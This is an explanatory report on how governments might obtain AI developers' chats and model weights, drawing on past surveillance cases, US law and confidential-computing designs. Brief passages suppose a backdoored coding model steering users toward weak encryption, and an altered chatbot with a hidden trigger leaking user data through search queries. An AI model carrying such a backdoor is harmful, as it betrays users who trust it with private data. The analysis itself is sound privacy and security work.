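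A company's freedom to refuse depends on how much the government can take away. A developer with large federal sales could lose contracts under the June 5 memorandum or face a supply-chain label like Anthropic's. One with no federal business could still receive an export-control letter.

Meta came closest to testing whether a developer could refuse the reviews. In late June it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to them, and officials were pressing it by email, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). The article mentions no penalty, and Meta told the newspaper that it expected to sign soon.

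## What have companies given intelligence agencies in secret without being ordered to?

American telegraph and telephone companies have secretly given intelligence agencies their customers' messages without a court order, and an encryption company reportedly took money to use a formula the NSA preferred. No AI developer is publicly known to have done anything comparable. These cases differ from PRISM, where companies acted under legal orders, and from the testing agreements AI developers have announced.

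### Operation Shamrock

During the Second World War, American telegraph companies had to show international telegrams to military censors. The Army wanted to keep seeing them after the war, so in August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask the companies. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in the 1970s, reconstructed what happened from Army memos and interviews.

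An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A vice president of Western Union then agreed to take part unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The Army's representatives went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that didn't cooperate. ITT's president agreed, provided the Attorney General found the plan legal, and RCA's president also wanted to hear from the Attorney General first. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The programme, codenamed Shamrock, still began within weeks, and the committee found no record that the Attorney General had approved it.

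The companies asked for protection from prosecution. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year his office tried to get Congress to legalise the programme, Shamrock. The bill never reached the Senate floor, partly because the Defense Department did not want a public debate. The companies got new assurances in 1949 and apparently never asked again, though Shamrock lasted another 26 years.

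RCA and ITT handed over virtually all their international telegrams, and Western Union handed over some of its foreign traffic. At first, government staff had to sort paper and film by hand. After RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape in the 1960s, the NSA could search the telegrams by computer and pick out those of Americans on its watch list, who included antiwar and civil-rights activists. By the programme's last years, its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies never asked what the NSA did with the telegrams. Similarly, if an AI developer volunteered a stream of chats for one purpose, an agency could later use a better model to search them for something else.

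In 1968, a Western Union official asked the NSA's courier about a microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. The courier said he worked for the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. Western Union stopped taking part in 1972. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the rest of Shamrock in May 1975, when it was producing less useful intelligence and was more likely to become public.

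The NSA and the companies denied that any money or favours had changed hands. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider, who investigated the programme for the committee, recalls recommending that it keep the companies' names secret because they had acted out of patriotism. The committee's chief counsel replied that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy. The committee named them over President Ford's objection, and people sued, saying the programme had violated their rights.

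### AT&T's room and the immunity of 2008

In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that President Bush had let the NSA monitor some international communications without warrants after the September 11 attacks. The next month Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, brought the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) evidence of a secret room in San Francisco.

The MIT Press Reader's *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* describes what Klein, an AT&T technician, saw. Cables connecting AT&T's network to the rest of the internet also ran to a "splitter cabinet" on the floor below, next to Room 641A. The splitter divided the light in the cables, sending one copy of the traffic onward and another into the room. Only workers with NSA clearances could enter, and Klein had none. EFF's *Technician Describes Secret NSA Room at AT&T Facility* alleges that AT&T diverted customers'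 emails there in bulk. The company documents in EFF's *Whistleblower Declaration and Other Key Documents Released to Public* support Klein's account of the equipment, but he could not see what the NSA kept.

AT&T customers sued in *Hepting v. AT&T*, one of 33 cases against telephone companies that the courts eventually handled together. In 2008, while the cases were pending, Congress required judges to dismiss any such case if the Attorney General certified that at least one of five conditions applied. The Ninth Circuit's *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011) lists them. Three cover help given under a court order, an official certification or a directive, and another applies if the company gave no help. The remaining condition covers help with counterterrorism work that the president authorised between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, if the company had a written request saying that he had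 authorised the work and that officials considered it lawful.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified that at least one condition applied to each company but did not publicly say which. He also denied that the alleged dragnet existed. The trial judge dismissed the cases, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in December 2011. As a result, the public never learned from the cases whether AT&T had acted under an order, helped on a written request or done nothing. A Senate committee had justified immunity by warning that companies facing lawsuits "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests in the future". The law still allowed claims against the government, but EFF's main suit against the NSA over the same surveillance also failed.

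### RSA's default

RSA Security sold encryption tools that other companies built into their products. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract to make a random number generator called Dual_EC the default in one of them. Encryption needs random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys. Dual_EC could allow this:

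1. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the result as its random number.
3. It multiplies *P* by *s* to get the next secret number.
4. Whoever chose the points could have made *P* equal to *d* times *Q* and kept *d* secret. That person could then multiply the result in the second step by *d* to get the next secret number, and so predict every later output.

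The output leaves out 16 bits, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the danger in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew *d*, and no public document proves that the NSA does.

RSA denied ever making a contract with the intention of weakening its products. It said it chose Dual_EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and then relied on the US standards agency, NIST. It did not directly deny receiving the money. RSA may well have trusted the NSA in 2004, but that does not explain why it kept Dual_EC as the default for six years after the researchers' warning. It advised customers to stop using the generator only in September 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents and a warning from NIST.

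Others besides the NSA could exploit Dual_EC. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its software. Researchers found that this person had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of Dual_EC, which could let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

An AI developer could do an agency a similar favour by training its coding model to prefer a particular encryption library. If the library were weak, the flaw could spread into thousands of programs without their authors' knowledge. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

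### The seeds that looked suspicious

Many people had similar suspicions about a much more widely used set of curves. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that NIST published them in 2000 and that each came from an arbitrary starting number, or seed. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining their origin. If it secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried millions of seeds until it found a weak curve.

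Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. Some searchers believed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its models had solved the puzzle in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result. Searching for a weak curve would probably have taken far more attempts than that origin suggests, so a backdoor is now much less plausible.

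The NSA's secrecy about the seeds was therefore poor evidence of sabotage. The case against Dual_EC is stronger because its design allows a backdoor no matter who chose its points, and because Reuters reported a payment for using it.

### What may a company volunteer?

The Stored Communications Act's ban on volunteering users' content applies even when an intelligence agency merely asks. The main exceptions allow disclosure when:

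- the user consents
- the company needs to disclose the content to run its service or protect its own rights or property
- the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury
- the company is reporting child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse
- the company came across the content by accident and it appears to concern a crime, in which case it can go to the police

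OpenAI announced in 2025 that it may refer conversations to the police if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Such referrals fit the emergency exception, but no exception allows a company to disclose a foreign official's chats just because an agency has a general interest in them.

The Act also restricts giving non-content data to the government, but it lets a company sell that data to a private data broker, which may resell it to an agency. If the Act does not cover AI developers, a developer that volunteered chats would be limited mainly by its privacy policy, consumer-protection law and other privacy laws.

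An official certification can also authorise a company to share content. Under the Wiretap Act, the Attorney General can certify in writing that the law requires no warrant or court order, that the request meets every statutory requirement, and that the government needs the help. The company is then protected from lawsuits and generally may not reveal the surveillance. But FISA usually requires an order or directive for such surveillance inside the United States, so an official could honestly certify only a limited range of requests. A developer that helped today on the president's authorisation alone could not use the 2008 immunity for such help, which covers nothing after January 2007.

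The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies more freedom to share information about cyber threats. They can give the government technical signs of an attack, including security flaws, despite other laws, and they have legal protection if they follow the Act's rules. They must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reports that Congress moved the law's expiry to December 11, 2026.

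Industry groups want to extend the cyber threat-sharing law's protections to 2035 through the defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the law lapses, companies could still report flaws they discover, but their lawyers might be more cautious about sharing data from customers' accounts.

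AI developers have already shared information about attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It banned their accounts, warned victims and coordinated with the authorities. It did not say whether it gave the authorities any chats.

### Why code, findings and weights are easier to give

A developer can usually share its own source code, research or model weights with its government without its customers' consent. Contracts with investors, cloud hosts or suppliers might limit this, but the Stored Communications Act does not. Executives could give an agency a copy of the weights without a judge's approval, and customers might have no grounds to sue.

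A model can memorise passages from its training data, so a developer that trains on users' chats could reveal some of them by handing over the weights. Sharing a model that a customer has fine-tuned on its own documents is riskier, and the contract may forbid it.

Companies have also given agencies early notice of flaws in their products. In 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft told US intelligence agencies about bugs before it released public fixes. Microsoft said this gave the government a head start in protecting itself. An agency could also use that time to break into foreign computers, although the report did not show that any agency had.

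### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Before the announcement, they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies did not mention any legal order. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

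The government had told the public about the discoveries three days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Only the NSA went further, warning of a "significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the administration then coordinated to calm the public.

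The companies had a good reason to keep the details private. Security researchers normally warn those who can fix a flaw before publishing it, and in this case many organisations would have to replace their encryption. Anthropic has published cryptographic findings that did not threaten systems in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic published more results that November, so it does not appear to give the government a veto over all its cryptographic research.

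But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. If the companies gave it enough detail, it could have used the weaknesses to read foreign targets' messages before those targets knew to change their encryption. Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how much time the NSA had. There is no public evidence that it used the weaknesses this way.

### Why companies agree

Patriotism probably explains much of the companies' cooperation with Shamrock, since a retired RCA executive told Snider that the Army's request had been reason enough for him. But the companies also wanted protection from prosecution, and ITT initially said no, agreeing only after the Army suggested it might be the only company to refuse.

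Money seems more important in RSA's case. Reuters reported that the $10 million was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. Other companies may fear losing government work. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the telephone company Qwest had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, and that the agency had hinted that Qwest could lose classified contracts by refusing. Qwest's former chief executive later said the government had retaliated, but he was fighting a conviction for insider trading, which gave him a reason to make that claim.

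AI developers have even stronger reasons than Qwest did to stay on good terms with the US government, since it has already shown that it can stop them from selling a model. Those reasons could make a secret request hard to refuse, even if nobody mentioned contracts or regulation, and could lead executives to offer something unasked. But the same motives can lead to open cooperation, so they are not evidence of a secret deal.

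### Is there evidence of secret help from AI developers?

No public document, court ruling or credible first-hand account shows that an AI developer has secretly volunteered users' chats, source code or weights to an intelligence agency. OpenAI's delivery of a model to Los Alamos was announced, and both companies acknowledged the cryptography reports within days of the government's warning. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Some critics point to his appointment, which gives the company a close link to the agency but does not show that it has handed anything over.

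Companies are probably more careful than they were in 1945. Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, writes that after Shamrock, lawyers became more involved and officials put agreements in writing. A written agreement makes it harder for either side to forget the terms, though it can still be classified.

The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because the earlier arrangements took years to come out. Shamrock stayed secret for 30 years, AT&T's room for about four, and RSA's reported contract for about nine. ChatGPT has been public only since November 2022. Transparency reports would not reveal such arrangements either, because they count government demands and leave out what a company volunteers.

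## Why would a government collect covertly what it could demand?

In 2013 Google and Yahoo were giving the US government foreigners' messages under Section 702 directives. That October *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA and Britain's GCHQ were also copying the two companies' data without telling them. The operation, codenamed MUSCULAR, is the best-documented case of a government secretly taking data from companies it could compel. No comparable operation against an AI developer is publicly known.

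### How the agencies tapped Google and Yahoo

Internet companies copy their users' data to several places so that the service keeps running if one fails. Ashkan Soltani told a US court that users' messages rarely stay in a single data centre (*Declaration of Ashkan Soltani*, 2018). In 2013 Google and Yahoo had data centres on four continents, linked by private fibre-optic cables. Google encrypted data travelling between users and the company, but removed the encryption at the edge of its own network, at a point marked with a smiley face in an NSA drawing.

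The Tico Times' *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), a republished copy of the *Post*'s story, describes the process:

1. The agencies copied the entire flow of data on the cables.
2. GCHQ put the copy in a buffer, which held three to five days of traffic before new data replaced it.
3. NSA software decoded the special formats that the companies used inside their networks.
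4. Filters threw out unwanted material, such as the traffic of Google's web crawler, and picked out what the NSA wanted.
5. The NSA sent the results to its headquarters in Maryland.

In the 30 days before January 9, 2013, the NSA sent back just over 181 million new records. Some showed only who had emailed whom and when, while others contained text, audio or video.

The leaked files are good evidence that the data came from inside the companies' networks. An NSA server held data in a format that only Google's own machines exchange, according to techyes' *New evidence surfaces that NSA and GHCQ tapped into Google and Yahoo* (2013). Another file contained instructions for unpacking a format that Yahoo used only on its private network. The *Post* reported that the interception took place on British territory but did not know exactly how it worked. ITPro's *NSA intercepts data from Google and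 Yahoo servers* reported that the NSA was believed to have gained access through an unnamed telecoms provider. If so, one of the companies' suppliers may have known about the tap even though the companies did not.

US officials did not directly deny the story. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said that the agency had no access to Google's or Yahoo's servers. But Reason's *Washington Post Explains How It Knows NSA Accessed Google, Yahoo Data* points out that he had not yet read the story, which was about cables between data centres. The next day the NSA (2013) said that it collects its targets' communications "irrespective of the provider that carries them", which sounds more like a justification than a denial. In another statement, quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Non-Denial Denial 241,352,052*, the agency denied using Executive Order 12333, its main authority for spying abroad, to get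 around FISA's limits. That denial does not rule out tapping the cables for another reason.

Google had begun encrypting the links before the story appeared. Its vice president for security engineering, Eric Grosse, had called the effort "an arms race" the month before. Mike Hearn, a Google security engineer quoted in *How we know the NSA had access* (2013), wrote angrily that his team had designed the system to keep criminals out, and contrasted the tap with warrants, sceptical judges and appeals. Yahoo had announced no such plan before the story, but it promised that November to encrypt its links and said it had finished by the end of March 2014.

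### Why the place of collection matters

US law can prohibit the government from tapping a cable in California but allow the same tap in London. FISA's main rule on cable traffic covers messages to or from a person in the United States only if the government acquires them inside the country, according to the definition in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance*. Most collection abroad falls under the White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), a president's instruction to his own agencies that Congress did not pass and that has no expiry date.

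| | FISA, Section 702 | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | A secret court approves the rules each year | The agency decides, under procedures the Attorney General has approved |
| **Targets** | Foreigners abroad who are likely to have intelligence of an approved kind | Mainly foreigners abroad; stricter rules for Americans |
| **Notice to the company** | The company receives a directive | None required |
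| **Challenge** | The company can go to the secret court | The order gives nobody a right to sue |

In 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned that the NSA was using similar methods, on a much smaller scale, on cables inside the United States. Judge John Bates ruled that this collection broke the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and was inconsistent with the Fourth Amendment. The court had no jurisdiction over the foreign links, and the NSA could presume that anyone using them was a foreigner. John Schindler, a former NSA analyst who often defended the agency, said its lawyers worked to "maximize collection by exploiting every loophole".

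The NSA's own account, *The National Security Agency* (2013), assures readers that staff outside the collection teams check those teams' work, and that the NSA never asks a foreign partner to do what US law forbids the NSA to do itself. But the rule about foreign partners would not have prevented MUSCULAR if the NSA considered the collection lawful.

Congress also supervises this kind of collection less closely, as Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2013, acknowledged. In 2022 the CIA released material on two reviews of its activities under the order (*Declassification of Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Executive Order 12333 Reviews*). According to The Hill, two senators had complained that one programme collected bulk data "entirely outside the statutory framework" that Congress and the public believed applied. The CIA withheld most of the review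 of that programme, so outsiders cannot tell whether technology companies were involved.

### What an agency gains

A Section 702 directive produces the communications of accounts the agency has already chosen, while a tap can collect everyone's, which lets analysts look for people they cannot yet name. Yahoo's internal network sometimes carried entire email archives, so the NSA could also read what someone had written years before it became interested in them.

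Such volumes used to be a burden as well, since nobody can read six million records a day. AI models can now do much of the sorting and summarising. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that using language models this way erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

A tap can also be faster once it is in place, because the agency sees messages as they pass and does not have to wait for a company's lawyers to review a demand.

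A company can't object to collection it doesn't know about, or disclose it. A company that receives a directive can challenge it in court, as Yahoo did in 2008, and can count it in the ranges it publishes for government demands. Its staff may also notice the collection and object, as Yahoo's security team did in 2015. If an agency suspects that a foreign spy works at the company, sending a directive could also alert the spy.

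Finally, an agency may want something that no surveillance order clearly covers, such as a developer's weights or every conversation that mentions a certain chemical. If Section 702 collection ends in March 2027, agencies will have more reason to collect abroad.

### What it risks

Covert collection can end abruptly when it becomes public. When Google and Yahoo encrypted their traffic, tapping the cables that carried it became far less useful to the NSA and to any other country's agency that had found them.

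Covert collection can also damage the companies' business. DW reported that Germany's DJV journalists' union responded to the story by warning its members against using Google or Yahoo. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans could not challenge surveillance under Executive Order 12333 in court. In response, President Biden issued *Executive Order 14086* (2022), which required surveillance to be proportionate and set up a complaints process for people in approved countries. The process does not tell complainants whether an agency collected their data, and it does not help a company whose cable has been tapped.

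The best reason not to collect covertly is usually that compelling the company is easy. A directive gets the agency readable text, sorted by account, so it doesn't have to decode the company's private formats. Tapping a cable to get the chats of one man in Jakarta would be expensive when a directive could produce them. AI developers also voluntarily give the US government early access to new models, and discovering a break-in could make them less willing to do so.

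### Foreign data centres

American AI developers increasingly use computers abroad. In 2025, for example, OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. No US agency is publicly known to have collected from an AI developer's foreign site, so outsiders can only infer how the use of computers abroad affects covert collection from the 2013 case and the text of the law.

Suppose the Jakarta man's chats were stored on a server in Singapore instead of Oregon. The US government could still try to get them from the developer with a Section 702 directive. The NSA could also tap a cable outside Singapore or break into the server under Executive Order 12333, without going to court. In Oregon, it would generally need FISA authority to do either. Singapore's government would also have power over the building and the people who work there.

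Storing data abroad can expose it to more governments and more methods of collection. Some business customers ask a developer to keep their data in their own region because they distrust US surveillance. Local storage may help them comply with local privacy law, but it can weaken their protection against covert US collection.

### Copying an American developer's weights

The NSA has a much weaker legal basis for stealing an American developer's model than for collecting foreign users' chats with it. Executive Order 12333 counts a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person". If a technique would require a warrant in a criminal case, an agency can use it against a United States person only after the Attorney General finds probable cause that it is directed against a foreign power or its agent. The order also defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign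 governments, organisations and people, and a Californian company's newest model hardly fits that definition.

FISA is another obstacle because it applies whenever an agency deliberately targets the communications of a known American who is in the United States, even if the interception happens abroad. In the 2013 case, the NSA could say that it was targeting Google's users rather than Google, but it could not plausibly claim to be targeting OpenAI's users if it intercepted a file containing the company's weights.

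This protection has gaps. OpenAI's Irish company is not incorporated in the United States, so it does not count as an American under the order. Section 704 of FISA also required a court order to target an American outside the country, but it apparently expired with the rest of Title VII in June 2026. If a foreign spy had already copied a model to a server abroad, an agency could argue that taking that copy was counterintelligence.

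In Britain, an equipment interference warrant can let GCHQ hack a company without the company's knowledge. As a safeguard, a minister and a Judicial Commissioner must approve the warrant, but a London developer would have no opportunity to object to it.

Weights could be intercepted while a developer is transferring them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in under three minutes. The developer sends a complete copy whenever it installs the model in another data centre, so an eavesdropper on an unencrypted link would need to capture only one transfer.

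Traffic between training sites can be harder to use, because when a developer trains one model in several places, the sites may exchange only updates to the weights. To reconstruct the model, an agency would probably need a starting copy, every later update and details of the training method. But developers also save complete copies during training in case of a breakdown, and if they send one to another site, the agency could take that copy instead.

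### Contractors and staff

An agency might find it easier to recruit someone who already has access. Technicians, cleaners and security testers can work at a data centre without being the developer's employees. Executive Order 12333 lets US intelligence agencies conceal their role in contracts with private companies in the United States. A developer could therefore hire a supplier without knowing that it also works for an intelligence agency, though the order does not permit the supplier to break the law.

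The order is stricter about placing people inside American organisations. An agency's undisclosed agent can join one only under procedures the Attorney General has approved, and only if joining is essential to a lawful purpose. The agent generally may not try to influence what the organisation does, unless he is working for the FBI in a lawful investigation or the organisation is mostly foreign and acts for a foreign power. An engineer who secretly retrained a model for the NSA would probably break this rule, while one who only passed on documents might not. These limits apply only to US agencies, so they don't stop a foreign service from recruiting the same engineer.

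### What encryption stops

Tapping the cables between a company's sites yielded readable messages from Google and Yahoo in 2013, but it would yield only scrambled data from a developer that encrypts all traffic between its sites. An agency could store that data and hope to decrypt it later, perhaps using a newly discovered weakness or a secretly weakened encryption standard.

Encrypting data on the cable does not protect it once it reaches the machines. In an ordinary system, the computer decrypts a user's prompt so that the model can answer it, and holds the weights unencrypted in memory. Anyone who controls that computer may be able to copy both, whether a hacker who has stolen an administrator's password or a technician with a hidden device.

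These methods are more likely to be discovered than a cable tap. An intruder has to get past access controls and may leave records of what he opened. Moving two terabytes out of a data centre can also trigger an alarm, though copying a few chats each day is much harder to notice.

Developers' statements are poor evidence that no covert collection has happened. Google said in 2013 that it was "not aware of this activity", and that was probably true. The public learned of the tap only because Snowden leaked the files. If an AI developer's security team found an intruder, it would probably call the FBI, which might not know that another US agency was responsible, or might not be free to say so.

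## Can an AI service be built so that its developer cannot comply?

A company ordered to disclose data can hand over only what it has or can get. EPIC's *Google's Location Data Policy Update* points out that police cannot obtain data that a company never collected or no longer keeps. An AI developer can limit what any government gets from it by keeping fewer chats, or by running its models on machines whose data its own staff cannot read. Keeping model weights from a government is much harder, because the developer needs them for its daily work.

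### Keeping fewer chats

Google did this by moving location histories onto users' phones, a change it announced in December 2023. It also promised to encrypt any cloud backups so that Google could not read them, according to the announcement quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google to Change How It Handles Location History Data* (2023). Geofence warrants had grown to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, and Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies' lawyers can learn from how Google ended them. The redesign may also leave the ruling in *Chatrie* with little practical effect, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

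Some AI developers promise business customers "zero data retention". OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company does not keep these customers' prompts or answers after processing a request. It makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for staff to review and report.

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. The company then worked with more than 100 customers to design a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a customer can hold the records in its own cloud account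 under its own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search them for misuse. OpenAI began rolling out a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

If a bank holds the records of its employees' AI chats, a government has to obtain existing chats from the bank or its cloud host. But the developer's model still processes every prompt as it arrives, so a court could order the developer to start copying new prompts.

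None of these terms help the man in Jakarta, who has an ordinary consumer account. A court order also overrides a retention policy. In *The New York Times*'s lawsuit, OpenAI had to preserve deleted chats and produce 20 million chats as evidence, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

### Why end-to-end encryption is not enough

End-to-end encryption can protect messages between two people because the company in between only has to deliver them. A hosted chatbot has to read a prompt to answer it, so the developer's server is one of the ends. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) notes that the developer still has data to give the police even if the prompt is encrypted in transit.

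In 2025 OpenAI said it was working on "client-side encryption" that would make ChatGPT conversations inaccessible even to itself. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) says it is unclear whether OpenAI's servers would never receive readable prompts or the company would only encrypt the chat history afterwards. Encrypting the history would protect past chats but not future ones. OpenAI also said that automated systems might pass cases of serious misuse to a small team of reviewers, who would need some way to read those chats.

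Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is so slow that no major chatbot is known to use it. Users who can accept a less capable model can keep their data from the developer by running a published one on their own computers.

### Following one request through protected hardware

Large companies have instead turned to confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading it. It depends on remote attestation, in which the hardware provides signed proof of which software it is running. The user's device checks this proof before sending any data.

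Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which Meta last updated in October 2026, describes one such system in detail. Suppose someone uses it to ask Meta's AI assistant a question:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential. This proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp but not whose copy it is.
2. The phone connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta. Meta's equipment then picks a server without knowing who is asking.
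3. The phone sends the server a random number. The server creates a new pair of encryption keys, and its AMD processor signs a report covering the random number, the public key and the software's "measurements". A measurement is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. The phone checks AMD's signature using a key built into the app. It checks the random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and checks that the fingerprints carry a signature from Cloudflare, which keeps a public log of them. If any check fails, the phone sends no prompt.
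5. The phone and the server agree on a temporary key. Because AMD's signature covers the server's public key, nobody in between can substitute their own.
6. The server decrypts the prompt inside a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. It sends the prompt to an Nvidia graphics chip, whose software it has also checked, and the model writes an answer.
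7. The server encrypts the answer, returns it and keeps nothing. If the user asks a follow-up question, the phone sends the earlier messages again.

The log makes secret changes difficult. An agency might want Meta to run a version that copies one man's prompts. Meta could write that version, but the man's phone would reject it unless its fingerprint was in the log, where researchers could notice it. Meta also could not easily send only his requests to the altered server, since its equipment does not identify which requests are his.

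A fingerprint doesn't show what the software does. Researchers have to get the software and examine it, which takes time and may not uncover a well-hidden flaw. Cloudflare maintains Meta's log as a simple list, without the mathematical structure that would let outsiders prove that nobody had removed an entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare too.

### Apple's, Meta's and Google's systems compared

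Apple introduced a system in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system as hiding prompts from Apple's own administrators as well as from outsiders. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so an engineer cannot quietly turn on recording during an outage. Each phone encrypts its request so that only a few servers can decrypt it, and the equipment that selects those servers does so without receiving the user's identity.

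Apple promised to publish every version of the software it runs, within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant update comes out, whichever is sooner. Outsiders could therefore see a new log entry immediately but might have to wait up to 90 days to inspect the software. Users still have to trust Apple's chips, its factory inspections, and the iPhone software that performs the checks, which Apple also writes.

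In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia, Intel and Google chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, hardware from at least two independent companies must verify the software on any component that could leak users' data. A government that persuaded one chipmaker to falsely certify a machine would therefore still need to persuade a second. Apple alone approves the software. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

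In May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a full chatbot mode, on the same infrastructure as its writing aid and summary tool (Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026)). The mode is meant to hide conversations from Meta, WhatsApp and the relay company. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* contrasts it with other apps' incognito modes, in which, Meta says, the operator can still see the questions and answers.

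Meta gives its program code to eligible researchers but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. In *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz calls Meta's transparency "still partial". Researchers can see when Meta changes a model but cannot check whether the model has a hidden trigger.

Web search is one of the few ways such a trigger could send information out of the protected machine. When a question needs current information, the model writes search queries that leave the machine unencrypted and pass through Meta to a search company. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of 100 characters each and does not attach the user's identity. But 500 characters is still enough for a name and address, so an altered model could in theory leak them. Users can read the queries afterwards and turn search off.

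**Google** announced its version in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes AMD processors that protect the early stages of a request and Google's own AI chips, which run the model on a hardened system. As with Apple and Meta, outside relays hide the user's IP address. Google publishes fingerprints of the software, but at launch outsiders could not inspect the attestation evidence. Google planned to allow this later, to reduce the risk of changes that nobody could discover. Until then, users had to rely on Google's internal checks more than Apple's users did on Apple's.

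Audits help but can leave out parts of a system. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 working days reviewing Google's system, but did not cover the AMD-based platform or the phone apps. NCC Group's review of Meta's system (2025) covered the protected virtual machines and the attestation process.

The companies best known for chatbots have published less. *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design in which protected hardware would guard both a user's data and a developer's weights. Irregular says the hardware would keep both from the cloud company that runs the machines. The paper is not evidence that Claude runs this way. After Meta's launch, Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* listed as an open question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would do the same for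 their chatbots.

### Attacks on the hardware

Protected hardware is much weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe encrypted data moving between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, including a key that Intel machines use for attestation. With that key, an attacker can pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one. Battering RAM, another attack from that autumn, used a $50 device to redirect the processor's reads from an older type of memory.

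Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers with physical access. This limitation matters more for government orders than for hacking over the internet, because a developer that receives an order can often open its own servers or ask its cloud host to. No court is publicly known to have ordered a company to attack its own protected hardware.

An agency that tampered with a few machines would also have trouble reading a particular person's requests. Suppose it controlled 1% of the servers and the system chose a server at random for each request. If its target sent 50 requests, the chance of intercepting at least one would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. The agency would then have to recognise the target from what he wrote. But a follow-up question includes the earlier messages, so a single request could reveal a long conversation.

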